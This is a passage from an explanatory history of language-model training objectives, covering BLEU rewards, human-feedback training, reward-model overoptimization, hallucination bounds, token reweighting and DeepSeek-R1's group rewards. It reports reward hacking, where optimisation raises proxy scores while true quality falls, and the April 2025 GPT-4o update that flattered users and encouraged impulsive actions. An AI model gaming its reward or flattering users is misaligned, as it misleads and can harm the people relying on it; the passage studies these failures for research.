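The dangerous translation scores 61 out of 100, and the good one scores zero because a single zero share makes the geometric mean zero. BLEU is less erratic over a whole test set, where some four-word runs always match. But it still counts a missing "not" as a small error, the same fault that critics found in log loss.

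Ranzato and colleagues, like Och, could not apply gradient descent directly to BLEU, so they used REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. The model writes a sentence by drawing each word from its own probabilities, and the training program compares the sentence's score with a predicted score. If the score is higher than predicted, the program makes the chosen words more probable, and if it is lower, less probable. Each update is the log loss update with the model's own word in place of the correct one, multiplied by the difference between the two scores.

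REINFORCE never worked by itself in these experiments, because a network with random parameters and about 10,000 words to choose from at each step almost never writes anything worth rewarding. Ranzato and colleagues therefore trained with log loss first, then used REINFORCE for the last two or three words of each sentence and gradually extended it back to the beginning.

With the new objective, scores rose from 17.74 to 20.73 BLEU on German–English translation and from 13.01 to 16.22 ROUGE on headline writing. Most of the translation gain could have come from training the model on its own output rather than from the new objective, because scheduled sampling, which also does this but keeps log loss, reached 20.12. On headlines, however, scheduled sampling did worse than ordinary training.

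The headline-writing model trained on ROUGE scored only 5.80 on BLEU, compared with 8.16 for one trained on log loss and 9.32 for one trained on BLEU. Ranzato and colleagues concluded that it is important to train on the measure used in the test. But if training on one measure of quality makes another worse, some of the improvement in the first is probably not an improvement in quality.

### Higher BLEU without better translations

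Google tested this with human raters when it built a neural translation system in 2016. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) objected that log loss does not rank wrong translations, although some are much better than others. Because BLEU suits whole test sets better than single sentences, the reward was a variant called GLEU. GLEU pools runs of one to four words, calculates the share of the translation's runs that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's runs that appear in the translation, and takes the lower of the two. In the example above, GLEU avoids the zero but still scores the wrong sentence, which lacks "not", higher than the good translation, at 0.67 against 0.40.

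Wu and colleagues trained each model on log loss until it stopped improving, then continued with the reward and a small amount of log loss. This raised a single English–French model from 38.95 to 39.92 BLEU, while English–German slipped from 24.67 to 24.60. For the human test they combined eight French models, and raters scored 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect):

| System | BLEU | Human rating |
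|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, log loss only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, then trained on GLEU | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | | 4.82 |

The neural system scored much better than the phrase-based one on both BLEU and human ratings. Training it directly on word overlap raised its BLEU score by 0.8 but did not improve its human ratings. Wu and colleagues offered three possible reasons: 500 sentences may have been too few, the BLEU gain may have been too small for people to notice, and BLEU may not match what people value.

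When Wu and colleagues adjusted the search for the best translation to favour complete sentences of a suitable length, the log-loss model gained 1.1 BLEU points on the development data, but the reward-trained model gained only 0.2. This suggests that some of the BLEU gain from reward training came from learning to translate the whole sentence at about the right length, which a simple adjustment to the search could also achieve. Because of the human ratings, Google left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data.

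### Learning a score from comparisons

If no formula measures quality well, a model can learn to predict people's judgements, and its predictions can serve as the score. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did this at OpenAI for summaries of Reddit posts. They objected that training on likelihood fails to separate invented facts from odd synonyms, and that it pushes a model to give probability to every human summary in the data, including the bad ones. They started with a GPT-style model, pretrained on next-token prediction and then fine-tuned with log loss on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts.

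First, paid labellers read a post and two summaries of it, then chose the better summary. The published data set has about 65,000 of these choices.

Next, they trained a reward model, a copy of the fine-tuned model altered to output a single number r for a post and a summary. The difference between two numbers gives the probability that a person prefers summary A to summary B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

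If summary A scores 2 and summary B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people choose A 73% of the time. It is trained to minimise log loss, which here is 0.45 bits if the labeller chose A and 1.90 bits if they chose B. Because it predicts which whole summary a person will prefer instead of the next word, an invented fact can count for more than an odd synonym, provided labellers notice it.

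Finally, they trained the summariser by reinforcement learning to maximise

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the post, y is the summary, π is the model in training, π₀ is the fine-tuned model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over π's outputs, the penalty is β times the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖π₀), so it mainly discourages outputs that π₀ would almost never produce.

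The model with the best total gives each summary a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × e^(r/β). Suppose the original model writes a dull summary 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the dull one 0 and the good one 3. The best new model then writes the good summary 69% of the time if β is 1, and 98% of the time if β is 0.5. Stiennon and colleagues wanted the penalty to stop the model from settling on a single kind of output, and to keep it near the summaries that the reward model had learned to judge.

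In 61% of comparisons, labellers preferred summaries from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit users' own. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate those users, the figure was 43%. Some of the improvement came from length, because the feedback models wrote longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between feedback and imitation, but after correcting for length, people still preferred the feedback model's summaries to the originals about 65% of the time.

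The experiment does not isolate the effect of the objective. OpenAI spent thousands of hours of labellers' time on comparisons, and Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality human summaries to train the imitation model on. Training on better examples with ordinary log loss might have closed part of the gap.

Log loss was a poor guide to these readers' preferences. When people compared pairs of summaries from the feedback models, the fine-tuned model assigned the higher log probability to the preferred summary in no more than half the pairs, and making that model larger did not reliably help. The reward model scored the preferred summary higher 62% of the time. ROUGE matched people's choices about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on the better summaries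 from the feedback models.

The reward model also had weaknesses. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. Training on the reward with a progressively weaker divergence penalty first improved summaries, then made them worse while the predicted scores kept rising. Eventually those scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Optimising ROUGE also improved summaries and then made them worse, but quality peaked sooner and at a lower level.

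### From summaries to instructions

OpenAI then applied the method to almost every kind of request its customers made. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) write in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Given a request for a story, GPT-3 might produce more requests for stories, which is a sensible continuation of the text but doesn't help the user.

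To train InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote example answers for fine-tuning and ranked four to nine model outputs for each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Labellers preferred the outputs of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of outputs, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

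These gains took little computation. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 to pretrain GPT-3. The small InstructGPT model was better than the large GPT-3 at doing what people asked, on the kind of prompt they sent, but that doesn't mean it knew more. GPT-3 had never been trained to follow such requests.

Ouyang and colleagues also found log loss misleading as a guide to when to stop the ordinary fine-tuning stage. Log loss on held-out examples was lowest after one pass through the contractors' answers and then rose, but more passes kept improving both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. They trained for 16 passes.

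Standard tests of language understanding were no better a guide to what users wanted. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of such tasks, rewritten as instructions, and labellers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The 2022 BigScience comparison of pretraining objectives relied on multitask fine-tuning and tests of this sort, so its rankings may have had little to do with what most users were asking for.

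Training on the reward made the models worse at some other things, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing plausible endings (HellaSwag) and French–English translation. OpenAI's remedy was to mix the original objective back in, so that the model maximised

average of [r(x, y) − β log (π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ × average of log π(pretraining text)

The last term is log loss on ordinary text with its sign reversed, and γ sets its weight. Adding this term made the falls in score smaller on all these tests and took HellaSwag above GPT-3's level, with little effect on labellers' preferences. The model still lagged behind GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Strengthening the divergence penalty instead of adding the term lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores. Log loss evidently protected abilities that the labellers' comparisons did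 not cover.

Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model also learned to favour hedging, because OpenAI had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed possibilities. Labellers also prioritised helpfulness when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, so the model was trained and tested with different priorities. Labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and most comparisons were judged by only one labeller.

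### How far a reward can be pushed

Stiennon and colleagues had seen quality rise and then fall, but measuring the curve precisely would have taken a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised against one of the smaller models and tracked how the gold score changed.

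They used reinforcement learning and also a simpler method, best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They measured how far the outputs had moved from the starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence in natural units is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score followed these curves:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

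The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the penalty. Roughly, α is the initial rate of improvement and β is how quickly the small model's errors reduce that rate. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, or about 150 answers to choose from. Choosing from more gives worse results, even though the small model scores them higher. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at log d = α/β − 1.

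Random errors alone would not produce this fall. If a reward is the true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, and both follow bell curves, an answer that scores 4 points above average will be, on average, 2 points above average in true quality. Stronger optimisation would therefore still improve true quality, though by less than the reward suggests. A fall requires another kind of error, such as a reward model consistently overrating outputs that become common only under strong optimisation.

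Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons no reward model did much better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at about the same divergence as a smaller model's. The divergence penalty made the model stop earlier on the same curve but did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

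Gao and colleagues also tested whether their best-of-n formula could predict new results. They chose it using data with n up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it with n up to 60,000. A team could in principle find its own α and β with mild optimisation and calculate where to stop. But it would need judgements from people, who are less consistent than a gold model that always gives the same answer. It is also harder to plan how many comparisons to buy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a 2026 paper that tries to develop such laws, notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of comparison data but found no explicit formula for its effect.

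Direct alignment algorithms do without a separate reward model. They train the language model directly on the comparisons, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall with these algorithms, using GPT-4 instead of people as the judge. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Smaller models relied more on length, and correcting for length did not prevent the decline.

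### Preferences from the start of training

All these methods pretrain a model to imitate all of its training text and then try to change its behaviour. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) applied human preferences during pretraining instead. They trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens for three aims: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information, and writing Python code that follows a standard style guide. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of the training text.

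One of their objectives, reward-weighted regression, multiplies the log loss on each segment by e^(R/β), where R is the segment's score. This is close to what critics of log loss had asked for, with a scorer determining the weights. Other objectives dropped low-scoring documents or lowered the probability of tokens in low-scoring passages.

Conditional training, which keeps log loss as the objective but changes the training text, gave the best trade-off. The training program puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each segment, according to its score. The model learns to predict both kinds of text, and users later put the "good" marker at the start of their prompts. The model can learn facts and grammar from an offensive passage without imitating the offence. Its outputs had an average offensiveness score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for ordinary pretraining, and after fine-tuning it did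 about as well on GLUE as the ordinarily pretrained model.

Korbak and colleagues also took ordinary models halfway or nine-tenths of the way through pretraining and switched them to conditional training for the rest. Conditional training from the start gave results as good or better on all three tasks, sometimes by a wide margin. They suggest this is because learning good behaviour is easier than unlearning bad behaviour, but say they have no strong evidence for it.

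The models were small, and the same scorers rated both the training text and the models' outputs, so the evaluation would have missed any problems the scorers could not detect. The method was also compared with supervised fine-tuning, not with the reinforcement learning used for InstructGPT. Another practical disadvantage is that a developer must choose the preferences before the longest and most expensive stage of training, whereas with post-training the developer can first see how the model behaves.

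### The sycophancy rollback of April 2025

In an online summary of *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, the researchers blamed log loss for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever view the user expresses. People's writing tends to be self-consistent, so a model that predicts it well will continue an opinionated prompt with text that shares its opinion. Human feedback can also cause sycophancy, because people like to hear that they are right.

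On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In the following days, the company wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI said it normally combines several weighted reward signals. For this update it had added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked helpful separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. InstructGPT's labellers had followed written instructions to judge answers to strangers' questions, whereas people pressing a thumbs-up button are often judging an answer about themselves.

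The tests before release did not stop the update because they mostly measured things other than sycophancy. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release tested for it. The update scored well on standard evaluations, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was also a weak safeguard, since a preference for flattery would raise both the new reward and the result of the trial.

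OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics looked good. It also admitted that it had given too little weight to how many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been much less common a year earlier.

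## 2019 to 2026: experiments on whether rare and important tokens are neglected

Developers who use human feedback still start from a model pretrained with log loss, so anything that pretraining neglected can carry over into the final model. Between 2019 and 2026, researchers tested parts of the argument that log loss neglects what is rare but important. They measured how well models predict rare sentences and facts, compared models with equal loss, and trained models with extra weight on difficult tokens. Most of these experiments measured rarity or difficulty and assumed importance, but some rare, hard-to-predict facts, such as a minor official's middle name, are useful to very few people.

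### Rare sentences in a language with known probabilities

We can't directly check whether a model underestimates the probability of an English sentence, because nobody knows the true probability. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) therefore used an artificial language, which was the output of a GPT-2 network trained from scratch on 1.5 million sentences from the web. The exact probability of any sentence in this language can be calculated. For example, "so what's going to happen?" is about 28 billion times as probable as one sentence about fisheries in a global financial crisis.

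They then trained new networks on 1 million sentences from the language and compared their probabilities for 500,000 fresh sentences with the true ones. The networks gave most sentences too little probability. Some shortfall is inevitable, because the average shortfall in log probability is the forward KL divergence, which can't be negative. The informative result is that the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences, though this may partly reflect length, because long sentences tend to be rarer and have more places where a model can lose probability.

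LeBrun and colleagues found no sign that the missing probability had gone to common sentences, as it should have if common patterns crowd out rare ones. They garbled each test sentence with up to 30 random changes, such as swapping or deleting tokens, and found that a network trained on 30 million sentences gave the garbled strings too much probability. The result fits Huszár's complaint, that maximum likelihood makes an imperfect model produce things never found in the data, better than it fits the claim that models learn common things at the expense of rare ones.

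More training data reduced the errors at first, but the improvement then levelled off for most sentences. A medium-sized network did only slightly better than a small one. After about five passes through 1 million training sentences, the medium network gave nearly the right probability to all of them, common or rare, but it still underrated new sentences. A lack of room to store rare sentences therefore doesn't explain the errors. These networks were tiny by the standards of 2026, so much larger ones might not level off in the same way. On the other hand, LeBrun and colleagues think their language probably has less structure than English and was easier to learn. They also counted every sentence equally, so the experiment doesn't show whether the underrated sentences matter.

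### Rare facts and false answers

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many pretraining documents mentioned both the subject of a factual question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when more documents mentioned both. This is what one would expect under the quantization model's assumption that networks learn the most frequently used things first.

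Larger models answered more questions about rare facts correctly, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that the models of 2022 would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions that little of the training text covered. Letting a model look up documents while answering made it less dependent on what was in its training text. Developers have since built much larger models, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes persistent failures on rare, specialised, cultural and time-dependent knowledge, even though scaling has improved average performance. The paper surveys earlier work, so it doesn't measure how far the newest models have closed the gap.

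A model that lacks a fact could say so, but a model fresh from pretraining often makes something up. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that log loss is partly responsible. Their argument uses an estimate due to Alan Turing. If 200 of the 1,000 birth dates in a text belong to people whose date appears only once, then about 20% of the birth dates in further text of the same kind will belong to people whose dates have not appeared yet. A calibrated model produces statements about unfamiliar people as often as real text does. It has no way to know their birth dates, and there are far more wrong dates than right ones, so most of these statements will be false. The bound is roughly

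rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n

F is the number of true facts, H the number of possible falsehoods, and n the number of training examples. If falsehoods outnumber facts by a million to one and there are a million training examples, the last two terms add up to less than 0.01. If calibrated, the model in the birthday example would then make false statements at least 19% of the time.

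The bound depends on the type of fact. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about who did what, when, where and why describe something mentioned nowhere else. A calibrated model would then be wrong in about half of its own statements of this kind. The titles of books and articles usually appear many times, so the bound doesn't explain why models invent references.

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a similar bound for answering questions about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, where knowing one person's doesn't help with another's. The bound depends on the share of questions that the training text answers exactly once, not counting "I don't know" as an answer. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears so often in the training text.

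A model can escape these bounds by being miscalibrated, for example by declining to answer or by stating only facts it has learned well. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this by concentrating a model's probability on well-learned facts, and the model made fewer false statements. Log loss penalises this behaviour because real text contains unfamiliar facts, and a model that gives them almost no probability predicts that text badly.

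This is stronger evidence against log loss than the finding that models know few rare facts. People mind a confident falsehood more than an admission of ignorance, and log loss doesn't reflect that difference. But putting extra weight on rare facts, the usual remedy, would not solve the problem, because a model can't learn a fact that its training text doesn't contain. Miao and Kearns in effect did the opposite and favoured common facts. Adding more text doesn't remove the problem either, because it repeats some facts that used to appear once but also brings in new facts that appear only once, such as details in the minutes of public meetings.

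### Equal loss and unequal ability

Thrampoulidis gives a theoretical reason to think that two models with the same average loss can differ in how good they are at other things. He studied a linear model that represents each context by a fixed vector, and showed that if the vectors have more entries than there are distinct contexts, and none of the vectors is redundant, then infinitely many parameter settings approach the lowest possible training loss. For example, if one entry is zero in every training context, the parameters that multiply it have no effect on the training loss, but they change the model's predictions for any new context in which the entry isn't zero.

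The choice among these settings therefore depends on the training procedure. Thrampoulidis shows that gradient descent matches the observed odds between tokens that followed a context, and separates those tokens by the widest possible margin from tokens that never followed it. Real language models aren't linear and see far more contexts than their vectors have entries, so the theorem only shows that such ties are possible.

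In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), Hong Liu and colleagues used simplified artificial languages, where they could train models to the lowest loss that any model could reach. They found three ways to get models with the same loss but different results on downstream tasks: training for longer after the loss had stopped falling, using a larger model, and changing the training algorithm. The models that did better tended to be those whose loss hardly changed when their parameters shifted slightly. These results show that equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability, but they don't show that rare tokens are the reason, because models at the lowest possible loss have neglected nothing in the pretraining data.

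Lizhe Fang and colleagues came closer to the critics' argument in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (2024). They investigated why perplexity is a poor guide to how well models use long documents. Suppose a contract names a guarantor on its first page and again 10,000 words later. A model given only the last page might assign the second mention a probability of 0.001, while one that uses the whole contract might assign it 0.9. The loss on that token differs by almost 10 bits, but the average loss over the whole document barely changes.

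Fang and colleagues found such tokens automatically by comparing a model's predictions with and without the distant text. Perplexity on these tokens alone tracked scores on long-document tests far more closely than ordinary perplexity did. When they gave the same tokens more weight in fine-tuning, models got better at those tests.

This supports the critics, because average loss concealed an ability that people care about. The experiment also defined a token as important if predicting it requires distant text, regardless of how rare or difficult the token is. The researchers could define importance this way only because they already knew which ability they wanted to improve. The definition would not have helped a team that had to choose an objective before knowing what users would need.

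### Better prediction and a worse match to readers

People slow down at words they didn't expect, so psychologists test language models by how well the log loss on each word explains the time readers spend on it. In early studies, models that predicted text better also explained reading times better. Studies since about 2022, using larger Transformers trained on more text, have found the opposite. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, reproduced both results with one collection of models, using reading times for stories, expository articles and newspaper editorials. As the models' predictions improved, they explained reading times better at first and then worse.

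Oh and Linzen attribute the decline to differences in memory between models and readers. After the words "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model gives "Tupelo" a high probability, but many readers never learned where he was born or have forgotten. Proper names are much more predictable to models than to readers, and the gap is wider for larger models. Llama 3, one of the models they discuss, was trained on up to 15 trillion words, at least 150,000 times as many as an English-speaking child typically encounters by the age of 12.

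Transformers also have exact access to everything earlier in the text. They predict repeated passages almost perfectly, which people can't do. They have only mild difficulty with sentences such as "The old man the boat", where readers stumble because "man" turns out to be the verb.

Models trained on log loss have learned many rare names, such as Tupelo, better than people have, even though log loss is supposed to neglect rare tokens. This is compatible with Kandpal's findings, because a model can miss most of the rare facts in its training text and still know far more of them than an average reader. Whether that counts as neglect depends on whether the model is compared with the text or with a person.

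Oh and Linzen also partly blame log loss, because it rewards only the word that came next. They suggest a loss based on the distance between word vectors, which would give some credit for other cities in the Elvis sentence. That might model a reader better, but it would be a poor choice for getting correct answers about where people were born. The article is an opinion piece, and they describe the evidence for their explanation as observational and preliminary. They call for experiments that check what each reader knows before measuring how fast they read.

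### Shifting weight to rare words

The most direct test of the critics' argument is to change the weights. Labeau and Cohen (2019), in *Experimenting with Power Divergences for Language Modeling*, trained LSTMs on two small datasets with objectives that generalise log loss. The one that helped rare words most was

log p(y) − (1/γ) log Σ p(y′)^γ

Here y is the correct word, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and training raises the total. When γ is 1, the second term disappears and training is the same as with log loss. Labeau and Cohen divided the words into five groups of equal size by frequency and measured the loss, in natural units, on the rarest group:

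| | Rarest words, log loss | Rarest words, γ = 1.1 | Overall perplexity, log loss | Overall perplexity, γ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 7.81 | 7.59 | 60.1 | 63.3 |
| WikiText-2 | 8.40 | 8.19 | 64.9 | 68.1 |

Predictions of rare words improved, but overall perplexity got about 5% worse. As expected, none of the alternatives beat log loss on overall perplexity when the program computed the objective exactly.

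The networks may not have learned anything more about rare words. The formula is equivalent to log loss on a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities, which raises each one to the power γ and rescales them to add up to one. For the sharpened copy to match the data, the model's own probabilities must be flatter than the data. If one word follows 99% of the time and another follows 1% of the time, the best model with γ at 1.1 gives the rarer word about 1.5%. This flattening may account for part of the gain, and an engineer can flatten an ordinary model's probabilities without changing the objective, by raising the temperature after training. The temperature is the number that divides all the model's scores before the softmax.

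### Giving difficult tokens more weight

Later methods let the model's own uncertainty determine the weights. Su, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MiLe Loss*, began by measuring how the perplexity of an existing 6.7-billion-parameter model varied with the frequency of tokens. It was about 4 on the commonest tokens, which make up 80% of text, about 14 on the next 15%, and about 16 on the rarest 5%. They first tried focal loss, which computer-vision researchers had developed for finding objects in images:

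focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ log p

With γ set to 1, the value Su and colleagues mainly used, focal loss multiplies a token's log loss by 1 − p, where p is again the probability of the correct token. An easy token with a probability of 0.9 has its loss reduced from 0.15 bits to 0.015, while a hard token with a probability of 0.1 has its loss reduced from 3.32 bits to 2.99. Focal loss therefore raises the ratio of the hard token's loss to the easy token's from 22 to 197.

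The effect on training is slightly different, because the weight changes with p. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) gives a formula for calculating it. By that formula, focal loss cuts the easy token's effect on the parameters to about a fifth and increases the hard token's by 13%. The increase is greatest when p is about 0.14 and disappears as p approaches zero. Focal loss is also not a proper scoring rule.

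Su and colleagues objected that focal loss misjudges tokens that have several good alternatives. After "I like playing", the next word might be "basketball", "football" or "golf". The correct word gets a low probability even if the model has nothing left to learn. Their own MiLe loss therefore bases the weight on H, the entropy of the model's whole prediction in natural units:

MiLe loss = −(1 + H)^γ log p

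The following invented cases show how the two methods set weights, again with γ at 1:

| Correct token | Its probability | Focal weight | MiLe weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expected one of two words in a familiar phrase | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| "not", when the model thinks one other word is equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| One of five equally likely sports | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| A random digit in a phone number | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.3 |

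With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the MiLe weight can reach 11.4, while the focal weight can't exceed 1. So MiLe treats the choice of sport as fairly easy and focal loss treats it as nearly as hard as possible, which is the improvement Su and colleagues wanted. But both methods give the most weight to the phone number, which nobody could predict, and less to the "not", which might reverse the meaning of a contract. The model's uncertainty is the same whether a hard token is something it has yet to learn or just noise. Su and colleagues acknowledge that a lot of noisy text could make their method harmful.

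They tested the methods by training models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests of common-sense reasoning, with five worked examples in each prompt:

| Parameters | Log loss | Focal loss | MiLe loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 468 million | 47.7 | 48.5 | 48.9 |
| 1.2 billion | 51.8 | 52.8 | 52.7 |
| 6.7 billion | 58.7 | 58.5 | 59.7 |

Focal loss helped the two smaller models but not the largest, as defenders of log loss would expect. MiLe loss improved the average score by about a point at every size, which fits the critics' view better. However, about half of its gain in the largest model came from LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage. The largest model's score on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, rose from 17.1% to 20.6% without worked examples, but its score on a second test of factual questions barely changed.

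The gains came with little loss in average prediction, as perplexity rose only from 5.47 to 5.49. It fell on the less common tokens and rose slightly on the common ones. With γ at 5, overall perplexity reached 6.32. These results support the critics only weakly. A gain of one point is small enough to need confirmation from repeated runs, and tests on three model sizes, all small by current standards, can't show whether it would persist in larger models. The tests also didn't measure the important tokens separately.

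### Separating what can be learned from noise

*Rho-1* (2024), by researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere, proposed a way to tell learnable tokens from noise. The researchers first trained a reference model on carefully chosen text. While training the main model, they compared the two models' losses on every token and trained only on the tokens where the main model's loss exceeded the reference model's by the most. Both models have a loss of 3.32 bits on a random digit, so the difference is zero and the program skips it. If the main model's loss on the "not" is 1 bit and the reference model's is 0.2, the difference is 0.8 bits and the program is more likely to keep the token. The researchers reported large gains on mathematics tests after using this method to continue training existing models on mathematical web pages.

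The method handles noise much better than focal or MiLe loss, and nobody has to label the important tokens. But the researchers still decided what was important when they chose the text for the reference model. A reference model trained on mathematics will favour tokens that help with mathematics. The selection also passes on information from the chosen text, so some of the gain may come from better data rather than from the weighting. Like Fang's, it is limited as a general method because somebody must know what the model is for.

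### Rare answers in fine-tuning

Klypa and Cherednichenko applied reweighting to fine-tuning. They argued that log loss makes a model copy the dominant patterns in a small set of examples, neglect the less common ones, and forget some of the variety it learned in pretraining. They compared several objectives, including GEM, an earlier method meant to limit forgetting. They proved that GEM is equivalent to log loss on a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities, which is Labeau and Cohen's 2019 formula with a larger γ. Their own objective, TOFU, combines this loss with the weights from focal loss.

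They measured variety by how much a model's answers to the same prompt overlap, and had another language model rate the quality. The results for a 12-billion-parameter model from Mistral on short writing prompts were typical:

| Fine-tuning objective | Overlap between answers (0–100) | Quality (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| Log loss | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| Focal loss | 29.3 | 4.1 |
| GEM | 27.7 | 4.1 |
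| TOFU | 21.2 | 4.0 |

Log loss more than tripled the overlap, and the alternatives reversed much of that increase with little loss of quality. With one exception, the pattern held across models from several developers with 8 to 14 billion parameters, which were larger than those in earlier studies. Scores on two tests of factual knowledge stayed about the same. The alternatives gave more varied answers than log loss, but the uncommon answers were not necessarily valuable.

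Mathematics is a better test of value because answers are either right or wrong. Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Qwen family and had it attempt each problem several times. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the model got at least one attempt right on 81.7% of problems when trained with log loss and 88.0% when trained with TOFU. But the share of all attempts that were correct fell from 60.1% to 46.8%, a much larger drop than the slight decline they describe for mathematics in general. On a harder set, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 30.9% to 38.6%, and the share of correct attempts barely changed. So the extra variety helps if someone can check the attempts and pick a correct one, but on GSM8K it makes the model worse for a user who asks only once.

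## 2024 to 2026: checkable rewards and new pretraining objectives

In mathematics and programming, a simple program can check whether an answer is right, and the result can be used as a reward in training. This checkable reward doesn't require a reward model to predict what people would prefer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made this kind of training prominent, but OpenAI disclosed little about how it worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in detail a few months later. In the same period, other researchers were revising the pretraining objective, partly because models trained on next-token prediction had failed to learn a simple task.

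### Sixteen answers to each question

For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They skipped the usual fine-tuning on human-written answers, because they suspected that copying people would limit the methods the model could discover. Instead, they trained it directly on questions in mathematics, programming and logic, which produced a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Training repeats four steps:

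1. The model writes 16 answers to a question, each with some reasoning followed by a result.
2. A program gives each answer a reward r of 1 if the result is right and 0 if it is wrong. It compares mathematical results with the known solution and runs code on test cases. Answers also earn a reward for putting the reasoning and the result in the required places.
3. The program compares each reward with the rewards of the whole group:

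   advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

4. The program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable. It limits how far the model can move in one step.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, leaving aside the reward for format. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare right answer has a larger effect. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. Comparing answers with each other also removes the need for a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward.

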